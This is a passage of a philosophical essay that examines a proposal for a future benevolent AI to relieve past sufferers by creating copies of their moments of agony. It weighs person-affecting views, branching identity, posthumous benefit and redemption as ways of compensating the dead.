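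Ann's expectation depends heavily on the choice of rule. Suppose the AI makes one continuation of each of her ten seconds. She dies after the tenth, so there are ten ways for her first second to turn out, from immediate relief, worth +50, to nine more seconds of agony before relief, worth −40. If her chances halve at every step, her expectation is about +40. If the ten outcomes are equally likely, it is +5. Both calculations involve the same experiences and the same amount of pain. The table for Chan's view also uses the halving rule, so its impressive result for just ten copies depends on that rule.

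### Merging the copies again

Yudkowsky described a related puzzle he called the "anthropic trilemma". Someone buys a lottery ticket and arranges for a machine to make many copies of him if he wins and merge them soon afterwards. Suppose every possible draw happens in some branch of reality, and he wins in one branch out of a million. If the machine makes a billion copies in that branch, about 99.9% of his successors will wake up as winners. After the merger, there is again one winner and 999,999 losers.

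Turchin lists the ways out:

- The trick works, and people can make themselves experience a win by arranging to be copied. Turchin calls this "anthropic magic".
- The player should expect to find that he has won, and also expect that he will have lost a little later, so his probabilities are inconsistent.
- Personal identity is arbitrary, and there is no right answer about what he should expect.
- More copies of an experience don't give it more weight.

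Turchin acknowledges that his scheme needs the magic to work. It also needs a rule for weighting merged minds, because he wants to merge the rescued copies. If the AI merges Ann's 1,000 continuations and then counts minds, there is one happy Ann and one in pain, and her chance of relief falls from 99.9% to 50% even though nothing bad has happened to anyone. Turchin can avoid this if weights add up when minds merge, as they do on Chan's view. But then a mind's weight depends on its ancestry and can't be found by counting, the method he used to get 99.9%.

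### Survivors, parents and people who know nothing of the scheme

Many people remember long agonies that no AI interrupted, which would be surprising if rescue were as likely as Turchin says. He replies that such people are at the end of one very improbable chain of experiences among many. Every billionaire remembers a life of business success, but someone picked at random from the past should still have expected to be poor.

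The reply explains why the rest of us hear from burn survivors. In our history the original line of experience always continues to its end, whether or not an AI makes copies somewhere else, so survivors' reports tell us little about whether it does. For a survivor herself, the halving rule gives a 1 in $2^{600}$ chance of remembering ten uninterrupted minutes of pain if the AI makes one copy for every second, and a chance of 1 if nobody makes copies. By Turchin's own method, her memory is overwhelming evidence that the rescue won't happen for people like her. He can't easily dismiss this kind of inference, because he uses it himself when he argues that torturers can't hold most observers, given that most people aren't in agony now.

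The comparison with an abusive parent, who excuses himself by saying he gives hope to abused children elsewhere, was aimed at the first version of the proposal. Turchin answered that the revised version is more like raising healthy children and telling them their lives used to be terrible but they are now cured. He admitted that lying to them might be wrong, and suggested thinking of it as a scary film or a bad dream. He added that he has often been relieved to wake from a nightmare, so when something bad happens he can hope he is dreaming, though "unfortunately" this doesn't always work.

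This removes the cruelty from the example, but the same excuse is still available. Suppose a charity hears of children who are being beaten in homes it can't enter. It raises a thousand happy children with false memories of those beatings, and reports that each beaten child now has a 99.9% chance of a happy home. Few donors would be satisfied, even if they believed the charity had hurt no one. They would say that the beaten children are still in the same homes. Turchin has to hold that the donors are mistaken, and that they would realize this if the false memories were accurate enough.

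The last objection is that a sufferer who has never heard of the scheme feels no better for it. Turchin concedes that most sufferers won't know they will be saved, though they may hope for it if their beliefs allow. But a person's prospects can be good without their knowing it. A patient who is about to receive morphine has better prospects than one who isn't, even if neither has been told. Chan accordingly values each perspective as the person would value it "if fully informed about its futures", so what the woman in the fire believed doesn't affect the value of her perspective.

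Because of her ignorance, each of the woman's 600 seconds felt exactly as it would have if nobody were ever going to copy her. The patient's morphine eventually enters his own bloodstream, and he feels the difference. But nothing the AI does will reach the woman's body, so the scheme is good for her only if she is the one who wakes up in the cool room.

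## Person-affecting views: whether past people have a claim to relief

If the person who wakes up in the cool room is the woman who burned, the AI has helped someone who already needed help. On the total view, it makes no difference whether she is that woman or a stranger, because a stranger's happy years would add just as much to the total. On a person-affecting view, who she is may matter more than anything else about the case. This view holds that an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people, and if the AI never creates the stranger, nobody is deprived of those happy years.

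### Caring about the people there are

Critics have claimed that utilitarians have a duty to produce children whenever the children would be happy. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that calculations of utility presuppose the people whose happiness is in question, so a child's future happiness is not by itself a reason to create her. In a passage that Arrhenius (2003) quotes in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, Narveson asks whose happiness a child's birth has increased and answers that it has increased nobody's, since the child may be happy but isn't happier than she was before she existed.

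Broome (2005) describes the instinct behind person-affecting views as caring for "the people there are" and wanting their lives to go better. A new child may delight her family or use resources that other people need, and these effects count for or against having her, but the goodness of her own life doesn't. Broome calls this the *intuition of neutrality*.

Person-affecting views also explain why it seems perverse to create new people instead of helping those who are suffering. Suppose an AI can either improve the life of Ben, a living man in chronic pain, by 50 units or create a stranger with a life at +50. On the total view, these options are equally good. Most people would help Ben. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* lists this judgement among the main attractions of such views, but then argues against them.

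Ann's life, like Ben's, has gone badly, but she, like the stranger, isn't alive when the AI makes its choice.

An argument from Broome supports treating the stranger differently from Ann. If living were better for the stranger than never living, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Ann did live, so if the AI could improve her life but leaves it at −100, that is worse for her.

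### Where past people stand

Greaves distinguishes several person-affecting views by whose welfare counts:

- *Presentism* counts only people who are alive now. (This is a different view from the theory of time with the same name.)
- *Actualism* counts everyone who ever lives in the actual world.
- *Necessitarianism* counts everyone who exists whichever option the agent chooses.

Presentism excludes Ann and everyone else who has died. It also excludes future people, and Greaves objects that it therefore can't distinguish between a future in which everyone's life is blissful and one in which everyone's life is hellish. The same objection applies to the past, since a presentist would have to say that a history in which medieval peasants lived happily is no better than one in which they lived in agony. Greaves finds few serious defenders of the view, if any.

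On actualism, Ann counts because she actually lived. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, refers to the welfare of "present and future actual people", which leaves out past people. But he is discussing whether to bring people into existence, and his reasoning doesn't require excluding them. He holds that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will suffer real misery, and Ann's misery was just as real.

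Ann also counts in full under necessitarianism, because she exists whether the AI rescues her, creates strangers or does nothing. Arrhenius notes that both actual and necessary people may be in the past. The dead are the clearest examples of necessary people, because nothing the AI does can affect whether they lived.

A possible child's status is much less stable. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes a problem that arises if a child's interests count only once someone has decided to create her. A couple may decide to have a child because her interests don't count yet. Her interests then count, so if her life would be bad, they should change their minds. Once they do, her interests no longer count, and they can decide to have her again. An AI deciding whether to help Ann can't get caught in this cycle.

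A commenter in an online discussion of obligations to the dead similarly says that the existence of future people is uncertain, while past people "may be temporally distant but their existence is certain". This should matter to anyone who thinks that moral status depends on the probability of existing. Floris (2026), for example, argues that people in the distant future matter now as "expected persons", but less than people alive today. We don't need to estimate the probability that Ann existed. But Floris gives present people higher status because they are persons now, and Ann isn't, so certainty alone may not give her the same status as the living.

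Even if Ann counts in full, she has no claim to relief unless the AI can do something that is better for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* suggests that present generations have duties of justice to future people but not to past people. It also suggests that they have other moral duties to past people, partly because of the rights those people had while alive. Present generations can't add good days to a dead person's life, so an AI that could would have a new way of helping the dead.

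### If the continuation is Ann, and if it isn't

Suppose a single continuation at +50 is Ann, and later good can make up for earlier pain. Her life then rises from −100 to −50. If the AI creates a thousand strangers at +50 instead, her life stays at −100. On the necessary-people view, the rescue is better by 50, and the strangers' happiness doesn't count.

If only necessary people count, the main objection to the rescue on the total view, that the AI could do more good with the same resources, no longer applies. Turchin lists among the costs of his scheme that an AI could create "much happier people de novo", and that alien civilizations might never arise because the AI has used up the matter they would have needed. Neither is a cost on this view. An AI that followed the view strictly would prevent any number of happy civilizations from arising if doing so gave Ann one more pleasant afternoon.

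*Harm-minimizing* views also favour Ann. On the version Greaves describes, the harm to a person in an outcome is the difference between her welfare there and the highest welfare she could have had:

$$\text{harm}(x, A_i) = \max_j w_j(x) - w_i(x),$$

where $w_i(x)$ is the welfare of person $x$ in outcome $A_i$. The best outcome has the least total harm to the people who exist in it. If the AI can give Ann one continuation and doesn't, it harms her by 50. It can't harm a stranger by failing to create her.

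If the continuation is a new person, Ann's life stays at −100 whatever happens to the continuation. Its memories of the fire give it no better claim to be created than any other possible person has. The AI therefore has no reason to create it for the continuation's sake.

Most people with person-affecting sympathies still think there is a reason not to create people who will suffer. Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) defends the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to have a child whose life would predictably not be worth living, but no moral reason to have a child just because her life would be good.

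If the asymmetry applies to whole lives, as Frick states it, it doesn't forbid the first version of Turchin's proposal, even though each of the 1,000 copies goes through a second of agony. The copies are happy afterwards, and each has a life at +40, which is well worth living.

Two arguments lead to the opposite verdict. One applies the asymmetry to observer-moments, so that a second of agony is a reason against creating that moment, whatever comes later. The other depends on whether the copies could have had better lives. If the revised version would have created the same people without the painful second, each copy is at +40 when she could have been at +50. On a harm-minimizing view, each copy then suffers a harm of 10, for a total of 10,000, and the first version ranks below creating nobody.

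The asymmetry is hard to justify. Arrhenius points out that Broome's argument works equally well for miserable lives. If existing were worse for someone than never existing, never existing would have been better for her, but there would have been no "her" for it to be better for. Bennett's appeal to actual people avoids this problem, because a miserable copy created by the AI would be an actual person whose misery counts. But a happy copy would also be an actual person, so her happiness would count too. An actualist may then have to say that creating the happy copy was good if the AI did it, and that not creating her was no loss if it didn't.

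The table assumes that each view includes the asymmetry and that the copied second of agony is a reason against creating it.

| Whose welfare counts | Who the continuations are | Copy the painful second | Copy the next moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Ann | reason against | no reason in favour |
| People alive now | new people | reason against | no reason in favour |
| Everyone ever actual | Ann | better for Ann, but with needless pain | better for Ann |
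| Everyone ever actual | new people | reason against | no reason in advance, but good if the AI does it |
| Necessary people | Ann | better for Ann, but with needless pain | better for Ann |
| Necessary people | new people | reason against | no reason in favour |

The pain in the third and fifth rows is needless because the AI makes Ann go through her first second a thousand more times, when the revised version would give her the same happiness without that pain. No view in the table gives the AI a reason to create unrelated happy strangers in advance.

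### One rescued branch or a thousand

If the continuations are Ann, her life divides into branches that share her first second of agony. On a rescued branch, she suffers for one second at −10 and then has a future worth +50, for a total of +40. On the unrescued branch, she suffers for all ten seconds and dies, for a total of −100.

| Continuations of the first second | Each rescued branch | The unrescued branch | Sum over all branches |
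|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −100 | −100 |
| 1 | +40 | −100 | −50 |
| 1,000 | +40 | −100 | 49,900 |

The sum counts the shared second only once and rises with every continuation, but no branch goes better with a thousand continuations than with one. Someone who asks how well Ann's life goes along each branch therefore has a reason to want the first continuation but little reason to want the other 999. By contrast, Ann's expectation in the moment of pain rises from −20 with one continuation to +49.9 with a thousand.

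The rescued branches also don't improve the unrescued one, where Ann suffers longest and seems to have the strongest claim. To improve that branch, the AI would have to continue her tenth second. Nothing else follows that second, so one continuation would be enough.

Thornley's paper contains an argument against judging branch by branch. He imagines surgeons who divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. Two people wake up, Lefty and Righty, and Anna's stream of consciousness flows without a break into both. Compare three options:

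| | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 (her whole life) | doesn't exist | doesn't exist |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

1. If only Lefty survived in Split B, Anna would have 10 and then 90, which is better for her than 80.
2. Adding Righty, whose life is also good, can't make Anna worse off. She would have no reason to bribe the surgeon to throw away the other half of her brain.
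3. So Split B is better for Anna than no split.
4. Split C is better for her than Split B, since it is more equal and has a higher total and average.
5. So Split C is better for her than no split.

But each branch in Split C is worth only 70 in total, compared with 80 if Ann is not divided. If Thornley is right, a person can gain from having more good branches even when each is worse than the life she would otherwise have had. A thousand continuations could then be far better for Ann than one.

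Someone who judges branch by branch could reject the second step, because Righty remembers being Anna, and along his branch the life that began as hers totals 20 instead of 80. Thornley would answer that Lefty's value to Anna depends only on how Lefty is related to her, which Righty's existence doesn't change.

Thornley uses the argument to show that person-affecting views run into the same problems as the total view once people can split, not to conclude that people should divide as often as possible. If each new branch of Ann adds its full welfare to her life, an AI should give her a 1,001st branch with welfare +51 rather than improve Ben's life by 50. This is hardly more attractive than creating a happy stranger while Ben suffers. On a harm-minimizing view that adds up welfare across branches, an AI that made one continuation when it could have made a thousand would have harmed Ann by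 49,950.

Averaging the branches avoids this result but has its own problems. In Thornley's example, only Lefty will exist, at −100. Anna can arrange for Righty to exist as well, at −10, but then Lefty falls to −180. This change raises the average from −100 to −95, although it seems clearly worse for Anna.

In Ann's case, both sides can agree that the first good branch is worth having if it is hers, but they disagree about the value of the other 999. A person-affecting view can therefore support a modest rescue. Turchin needs many branches for a different reason, which is to make the painful moments improbable.

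### Whether the AI must save all possible minds

Turchin wants to save every possible mind because he assumes that everything possible exists. On a person-affecting view, how much this task matters depends heavily on whether that assumption is true.

Suppose first that our universe is the only one. Possible minds then vastly outnumber the roughly $10^{11}$ human beings who have ever lived. On a view that counts only actual people, merely possible minds don't matter unless the AI creates them, so the AI has no more reason to rescue a merely possible person from a merely possible fire than to rescue a character in a novel.

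The AI would still have some reason to guess at the identity of real victims whose records are lost. It is certain that the woman in the fire existed, but no particular mind the AI generates is certain to be hers. If a million candidates fit the evidence equally well and the AI creates a thousand of them, the chance that she is among them is 1 in 1,000. If her rescue would be worth 50 to her, the expected benefit is

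$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 50 = 0.05.$$

The other 999 or more minds would be new people, whose happiness gives the AI no reason to create them. Almost any help for a living burn patient would then be a better use of its resources.

If everything possible exists, then every possible person is actual and exists whichever option the AI chooses, so neither actualism nor necessitarianism excludes anybody. If sufficiently similar copies are also the same person, the AI can't create a new person, because any mind it runs will be another branch of somebody who already exists elsewhere. The distinction between making existing people happy and creating happy people disappears.

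This is awkward for a person-affecting defence of Turchin's scheme. His assumption gives every possible sufferer a claim, but it gives the happy strangers claims too, so Ann loses her advantage over them. The AI could say that, for each stranger, it was improving the prospects of an existing person who, on Turchin's assumption, is also burning in some universe.

Counting only people in our own universe as actual would keep the advantage, but location seems a poor reason to ignore people in other universes if they suffer just as much. An AI that did ignore them might still cooperate in Turchin's scheme by creating continuations for the dead of other universes in exchange for other AIs doing the same for ours.

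### Priority for people who were worse off

The commenter who contrasted past and future people also argues that past people were much poorer than people today, and probably poorer than future people will be, so "egalitarianism pushes in favour of helping them".

Valuing equality for its own sake is hard to combine with a person-affecting view. Arrhenius imagines that two men, Krister and Erik, both become happier, but Krister more so. An egalitarian may say the new inequality makes the outcome worse in one respect, but some theorists ask for whom it is worse. Similarly, the AI could reduce the inequality between the living and the dead by impoverishing the living, which would help no one.

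The argument works better as one for *priority*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Greaves notes that theorists could easily construct prioritarian versions of the standard views. One way to do this is to transform each person's lifetime welfare $u$ before adding, for example with

$$f(u) = -100\,e^{-u/100}.$$

This function rises more steeply for people who are worse off. The table shows the value of giving 50 units to four people, including Carla, a living woman whose life has gone as badly as Ann's.

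| Who receives 50 units | Lifetime welfare before and after | Moral value of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −100 to −50 | 107 |
| Carla, who is alive | −100 to −50 | 107 |
| The woman in the fire | +20 to +70 | 32 |
| A living man who is doing well | +50 to +100 | 24 |

Ann has priority over the man who is doing well, but not over Carla. Priority depends on how badly a person's life went, regardless of when they lived. A medieval queen who had a long and happy life would come after a child with a painful disease today. The woman in the fire gets only a little extra weight, because her life was good apart from its last ten minutes. She would rank much higher if priority depended on a person's worst moments.

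Priority can strengthen a person's claim only if the AI can improve that person's life. If the continuations are new people, the AI adds nothing to Ann's −100, so there is no benefit to give extra weight to. Applying priority to branches instead of people doesn't help, because the worst-off branch is the one in which Ann suffers for ten seconds, and continuations of her first second don't improve it. Priority gives a reason to create the continuations only if we treat all the branches as parts of a single life.

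### Non-identity and cycles

The usual objections to person-affecting views concern people whose existence depends on the choice. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer illustrates the *non-identity problem* with an imagined carbon policy that would be slightly worse for everyone alive now but would give trillions of people much better lives two centuries later. The policy would also change when people conceive children, so the later population would be different people, and carrying on as before would not be worse for any of them.

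This problem doesn't arise for the dead as long as the AI acts after they have lived and doesn't try to undo history. Whatever the AI chooses, Ann is the same person and has lived through the same ten seconds. Greaves also objects to necessitarianism because adding an option can change who counts. That can happen to a possible child, who exists under only some options, but not to Ann, who exists under all of them.

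Both problems arise again if the continuations are new people. Suppose the AI can create either a continuation of Ann who remains troubled by her memories, at +30, or a carefree stranger, at +50. On what Thornley calls *narrow* views, either choice is permissible, because the two are different people and neither would exist otherwise. *Wide* views treat the two as counterparts and require the AI to create the happier stranger if it creates either of them.

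Arrhenius shows that person-affecting comparisons can also go round in a circle. Let the AI choose which two of three new minds, X, Y and Z, to create:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 10 | 5 | doesn't exist |
| Outcome B | doesn't exist | 10 | 5 |
| Outcome C | 5 | doesn't exist | 10 |

If existing can't be compared with never existing, each comparison depends only on the mind that exists in both outcomes. B is then better than A because it is better for Y, C is better than B because it is better for Z, and A is better than C because it is better for X. These rankings form a circle, and Ann's life doesn't affect them because it is at −100 in all three outcomes. If all three minds are branches of Ann, however, only one person is affected, and there is no circle if one can say how good each combination of branches is for her.

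Mogensen sets out an argument, which he credits to Teruji Thomas, that neutrality conflicts with other judgements about new people. In this version with slightly different numbers, the AI chooses among four outcomes, and Ann's life is again the same in each:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | −2 | doesn't exist | doesn't exist |
| Outcome 2 | doesn't exist | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome 3 | 2 | 2 | doesn't exist |
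| Outcome 4 | −2 | 7 | doesn't exist |

Outcomes 2 and 3 seem equally good, since each adds two people at +2. Outcome 4 has the same people as outcome 3 and more welfare, so it is better than both. If outcome 2 were better than outcome 1, outcome 4 would also be better than outcome 1. But outcome 4 only adds a happy person, Q, to outcome 1, and neutrality implies that adding her is not an improvement. So outcome 2 can't be better than outcome 1, even though it replaces a miserable person with two happy ones.

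Mogensen finds this absurd and rejects neutrality. A strict defender could instead deny that outcomes 2 and 3 are equally good, because they contain different people. But she would have trouble explaining why an AI about to create a miserable copy of Ann should create two happy strangers instead. This is easier to explain if the copy is Ann, because the AI would be worsening a life that has already gone badly.

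## Compensating the dead instead of diluting their pain

Turchin wants each moment of agony to be most likely followed by relief. A friendly AI could have the more modest aim of doing Ann some good, while accepting that her ten seconds were exactly as bad as they felt. If her life has a value of −100 and the AI gives her something worth 100, her life's overall value becomes zero, although the pain in it still totals −100.

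The obvious way to compensate her is to give her a second life. More surprisingly, the AI might also be able to benefit her while she stays dead.

### A second life

A short forum post suggests that a future civilization could partly "redeem" bad lives by recreating past people in conditions where they would flourish. Its author normally cares only about total happiness, but feels strongly that someone whose life was miserable, or ended in murder or disease, should get another chance.

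The post's proposal also involves many copies, but only because the records of a dead person are incomplete. The author guesses that it would take between a thousand and a million plausible versions to produce one in which the dead person would recognise herself. The other versions would not compensate her, but they would be people too and would need decent lives of their own.

One good continuation of Ann's tenth second is enough to compensate her, because compensation doesn't depend on what she should expect next. A friendly AI therefore doesn't need to create more continuations of her than malevolent AIs do. If a malevolent AI then made a million Anns in torment, it would do her terrible new harm, but it wouldn't take away the good life she already had.

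It is harder to say how good the second life must be. Ann needs +100 on the scale used so far, but people who think no happiness can offset extreme suffering will say no second life is long enough.

### Why bring back the dead at all

In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin considers the objection that an AI should create healthy new people instead of resurrecting the dead, who would be maladapted and need expensive rehabilitation. He replies that nobody reasons this way about the living. Societies care for disabled and terminally ill people, although it would be much cheaper to create embryos and pay surrogate mothers to bear healthy children.

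The comparison shows that people don't regard one another as replaceable. But one reason to have hospitals is that patients will suffer if nobody looks after them. That reason doesn't apply to resurrecting Ann, who will feel nothing more if the AI leaves her dead.

Turchin also appeals to the bonds between parents, children and friends, and to the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who thought people have an obligation to resurrect their ancestors. If an AI revived only one person, she would be lonely, and she would have the same obligation to her own parents. Turchin concludes by induction that everyone who ever lived should return, and perhaps animals too.

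This argument could apply even to the woman in the fire, whom nobody alive remembers. A revived great-grandmother would want her own parents back, and after enough steps someone would ask for the woman or for her mother. But this also means that the first revival commits the AI to all the others, which would take a lot of resources. An AI without enough resources to revive everyone might take this as a reason not to start.

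### Living through it twice

Turchin's AI would recover the dead by simulating human history. It would start from known conditions, steer events towards recorded outcomes, such as Homer composing the *Iliad*, and save each mind at the moment of death. Simulating everyone takes less computation per person than simulating one life, because a single life already involves hundreds or thousands of other people.

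Skipping pain makes the simulation less faithful, so Turchin would skip only extreme pain, such as the pain of burning to death, which most people never experience. Everyone would therefore live through their illnesses, bereavements and hunger again. Turchin admits that not everybody would accept this, even if paradise followed.

The table uses invented numbers for a farm labourer whose life came to −40 because of decades of hunger, none of it intense enough for the AI to skip. It assumes that the simulated man and the revived man are both the original labourer.

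| | First life | Simulated repetition | Second life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revival | −40 | none | none | −40 |
| Revival without repeating the hunger | −40 | none | +50 | +10 |
| Revival through a full simulation | −40 | −40 | +50 | −30 |

The second life would more than make up for his first life, but not for both that life and its repetition. The woman in the fire would do better, because the AI would skip her worst ten minutes. So the method does least for people whose lives were steadily miserable, many of whom have the strongest claim to compensation.

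### People who would rather stay dead

Some of the dead would not have wanted a second life. Turchin expects that an AI could usually solve the problems that made them want to die, such as intense pain, humiliation or unrequited love. In extreme cases, he would split the person into two personalities, one with the parts of her that want to live and one with the parts that want to disappear, and switch off the second. People who had objected in advance to simulation would appear only as background characters in other people's simulated lives, like those in a computer game.

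Splitting doesn't solve the problem of consent, because it secures a person's agreement to be alive by removing everything in her that disagreed. If a hospital removed the part of a patient that refused treatment, nobody would say it had obtained her permission.

Turchin also argues that an AI should sometimes override a refusal. If benevolent AIs respect it and malevolent ones don't, then refusing makes a person more likely to be woken by a malevolent AI, which may be what she feared. He thinks the AI should do what she would have wanted if she had known this. But the argument brings back the contest over numbers, and it applies only to people who refused out of fear, not to those who had simply had enough of life and weren't mistaken about the odds.

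For religious people, Turchin suggests an afterlife that at first resembles the one they expected. The AI would then gradually teach them what has really happened. They would begin their second lives with a false belief about where they were, so any agreement they gave at that stage would be worth little.

The woman in the fire left no instructions, and the AI can't ask her without bringing her back. It could revive her for an hour and let her choose whether to stay alive. That seems fair to someone who had no opinion, but the revival itself would override the wishes of anyone who wanted never to wake again.

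### Benefits without revival

Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, thinks most people would deny that anything that happens after a person's death can be good or bad for her. But he points out that two of the three main kinds of theory about well-being allow it. *Desire theories* hold that it is good for people to get what they want, and *objective list theories* hold that certain things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. The third, *hedonism*, rules out benefits and harms after death because it holds that only pleasure and pain are ultimately good or bad for anyone.

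In Heathwood's example, Zed wants his family to cremate him when he dies. If they bury him, they frustrate his desire, and on a desire theory this is bad for him. The main argument that people can be harmed after they die starts with a case about the living. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, though he never finds out or suffers from it. Many people think this is a misfortune for him. If an event can harm someone without affecting his experience, it is unclear why it should matter whether he is alive.

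The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus gives a reason. While Zed exists, nobody has buried him, and by the time they do, he no longer exists to be harmed. George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg answered that the person harmed is the living Zed, at the time he had the desire. Feinberg had earlier said that a person's interests survive her and are the true subjects of harm, but he abandoned this view because it treated each interest as if it were a little person.

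Heathwood argues that the answer doesn't involve backward causation, though it may sound as if it does. Suppose Mia announces today that she is smoking her last cigarette, and in five years she smokes another. Her lapse makes today's announcement false without affecting the past, because the announcement was false all along, though nobody knew it. Similarly, if Zed's family bury him, he always had a desire that was going to be frustrated.

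An AI could use this to benefit the woman in the fire. Suppose she wanted people to keep singing her brother's songs, and the AI finds them in an archive and teaches them to a choir. On Pitcher and Feinberg's view, this was good for her while she was alive, because her wish was going to come true.

Defenders disagree about whether such a benefit could raise her well-being at that earlier time. Donald Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that it could. Many desires take time to satisfy, so the satisfaction and the benefit already extend beyond a single instant, and he sees no good place to set a limit on how far they extend. David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, denies that a later event can make anyone's past days better or worse.

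Richard Brandt raised a further difficulty with the example of his six-year-old son, who wanted to ride a roller coaster on his own fiftieth birthday. If the son no longer wants to when the day comes, nobody needs to arrange it. The same may apply to the dead, who no longer want anything. One reply is that the boy probably wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty, whereas nobody's wish to be cremated depends on still having that wish when the time comes. But Heathwood imagines that the boy wanted the ride even if he later changed his mind. Missing it still seems no loss to the man of fifty.

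Even if desire theories are right, an AI acting three centuries after the fire can do little for the woman. Most of what she wanted probably concerned people who have since died. Her strongest desire during the fire was for the pain to stop, and nobody can satisfy it now because it was a desire about those ten minutes.

Injustice may be easier to reduce than pain. Stemplowska argues in *Duties to the Dead* that the living can still reduce some of the injustice that dead people suffered, and sometimes have a duty to. If a court had wrongly hanged the woman for arson, a pardon might reduce the injustice, though it wouldn't undo the hanging. A pardon couldn't help in the same way after an accidental fire, because there would be no verdict to reverse.

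### Rosa and the cult

If events after death can be good or bad for someone, enough of them might outweigh her whole life. In *Posthumous Repugnancy*, Kultgen (2022) imagines Rosa, who dies contented at a hundred. Her only unfulfilled desire is a mild one, that people always speak well of her. After her death, her neighbours decide she was the Antichrist and start a cult that speaks ill of her every day for thousands of years.

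Suppose Rosa's life was worth +100 and each insult lowers that value by 0.001. After 100,000 insults, or about 274 years at one a day, the value reaches zero, and the next insult makes her life not worth living. Kultgen finds this unbelievable. If it were true, it could be reasonable for Rosa at thirty to give up seventy splendid years to avoid the insults.

He considers several ways out:

- Perhaps the cult can frustrate Rosa's desire only once. But suppose two men both want their partners to be faithful, and neither ever learns that one partner shared a single kiss with someone else while the other had an affair for years. If unfelt harms exist at all, the second man suffered more.
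- Perhaps no amount of harm after death can outweigh any harm during life. Then the slightest twinge would be worse for Rosa than an eternity of slander, and harm after death would hardly matter.
- Perhaps the insults harm her less and less, or stop harming her at some limit. Then two identical insults could differ in how bad they are for her merely because one came later.

Kultgen concludes that nothing can harm the dead. If he is right, nothing can benefit them either, since it is hard to see how one could be possible without the other.

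The same arithmetic makes it far too easy to compensate Ann. If she had wanted people to speak well of her, an AI could set up a society of admirers, and after 100,001 compliments her life of agony would have become worth living. Kultgen cites a similar argument by Ben Bramble, who says that Vincent van Gogh's life was unfortunate despite his enormous fame after his death.

A defender of posthumous benefits could accept a limit, along with the odd result that identical compliments differ in value. But a limit low enough to stop compliments from rescuing Ann's life would also stop the AI from compensating her for very much.

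### Giving a misfortune a meaning

Velleman thinks nobody can improve a past day, but he argues that later events can change how much that day matters to the value of a life. He compares two people who each have ten bad years of marriage followed by happiness. One divorces, remarries happily, and regards the first marriage as a dead loss. The other stays, and the troubles become the foundation of a happy marriage. The bad years are equally bad and the good years equally good, but Velleman thinks the second life may be better because its bad years are "not just offset but redeemed".

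His explanation is that the value of a life depends partly on its story, not only on the sum of its moments. According to the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), a later event affects the meaning of an earlier one by limiting what people can truthfully say and appropriately feel about it. If the woman's death had led her town to replace its thatched roofs, it would no longer be true that she died for nothing, though she would still have been in agony.

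A second life does not by itself redeem anything in this sense. Velleman says that a politician who struggles for years and then wins an election has earned a reward, while one who wins the lottery and retires has merely had a windfall, which makes the struggle superfluous. Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, adds that even a causal connection isn't enough. A songwriter fails for years, takes a job in a coffee shop to pay the rent, and meets a man there who shares her love of the outdoors. Her failure led to the relationship, but the relationship doesn't redeem her sacrifices for music, because music plays no part in what makes it good. Liu thinks redemption requires a link between what was bad about the earlier event and the later good, such as a lesson learned from a mistake.

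An AI that woke the woman in a cool room and gave her a thousand happy years would be giving her a windfall. To redeem her suffering in the fire, she would have to use the experience, perhaps by comforting others who had burned. Even then, Liu's account may not apply. Liu develops it for mistakes and sacrifices, and leaves a full defence of extending it to misfortunes that simply befall people for later work. Finding a use for the woman's agony would also be somewhat contrived if the AI could comfort everybody itself.

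A hedonist rejects both posthumous benefits and redemption, because the choir's singing gives the dead woman no pleasure and a better story does not change the pleasures and pains in her life. If she came back and took comfort in the thought that her death had saved others, the hedonist would count that comfort as a new pleasure, but it would not change how bad the fire was for her. A hedonist can therefore accept only the first kind of compensation, a second life with enough happiness in it, and only if the person who lives it is the woman who burned.

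### Whether compensation is relief

The philosopher and theologian Marilyn McCord Adams made an ambitious claim about what later good can do for a sufferer. She called certain evils *horrendous*, including slow starvation and having to choose which of one's children will live. Suffering or doing such things, she says in a passage reproduced in Secular Frontier's *Marilyn McCord Adams on Horrendous Evils* (2014), would give most people reason to doubt that their lives have any positive meaning. *Evil and the Limits of Theology* explains that she thought a good God has to be good to each individual, not merely make the world good overall.

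Adams distinguished *balancing off* an evil from *defeating* it. An evil is balanced off when enough good is added to outweigh it, and defeated when it becomes part of a larger good that gives it a positive meaning in the sufferer's own life. A victim might come to see her agony as something she shared with Christ, or receive God's thanks for enduring it. Many victims die before this can happen, and in *Horrors in theological context* Adams says her view looks forward to the resurrection of the body. Unlike the theologians who expect God to remove past evils, she thinks the evil remains in history but its place in the person's life changes.

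A friendly AI could resurrect the woman and balance off her ten minutes of suffering many times over, but it couldn't give her the relationship with God. Its thanks would mean much less than God's, since it is only another creature that arrived after she had suffered. So someone who agrees with Adams that horrendous evils require defeat would probably think the AI's compensation falls short.

Even complete defeat would not help the woman while she is burning. During her fifth minute she doesn't know that she will wake up, and the fact that she will doesn't weaken the pain. Velleman's theory supports this reply, since he insists that the bad times in a redeemed life are no less bad for being redeemed. The revived woman may say she is glad to have lived her whole life, including the fire, and she is an authority on her life as a whole. But she is speaking from the cool room, and she can't accept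 the pain on behalf of the woman who was burning.

How damaging this is depends on whether we assess welfare over whole lives or moment by moment. Adams assesses the woman's whole life, so a later good can change the assessment. Someone who cares only about observer-moments will say the AI has added pleasant moments and left the 600 seconds of agony as they were. Turchin originally aimed to provide a way out of each of those seconds, which compensation doesn't attempt.

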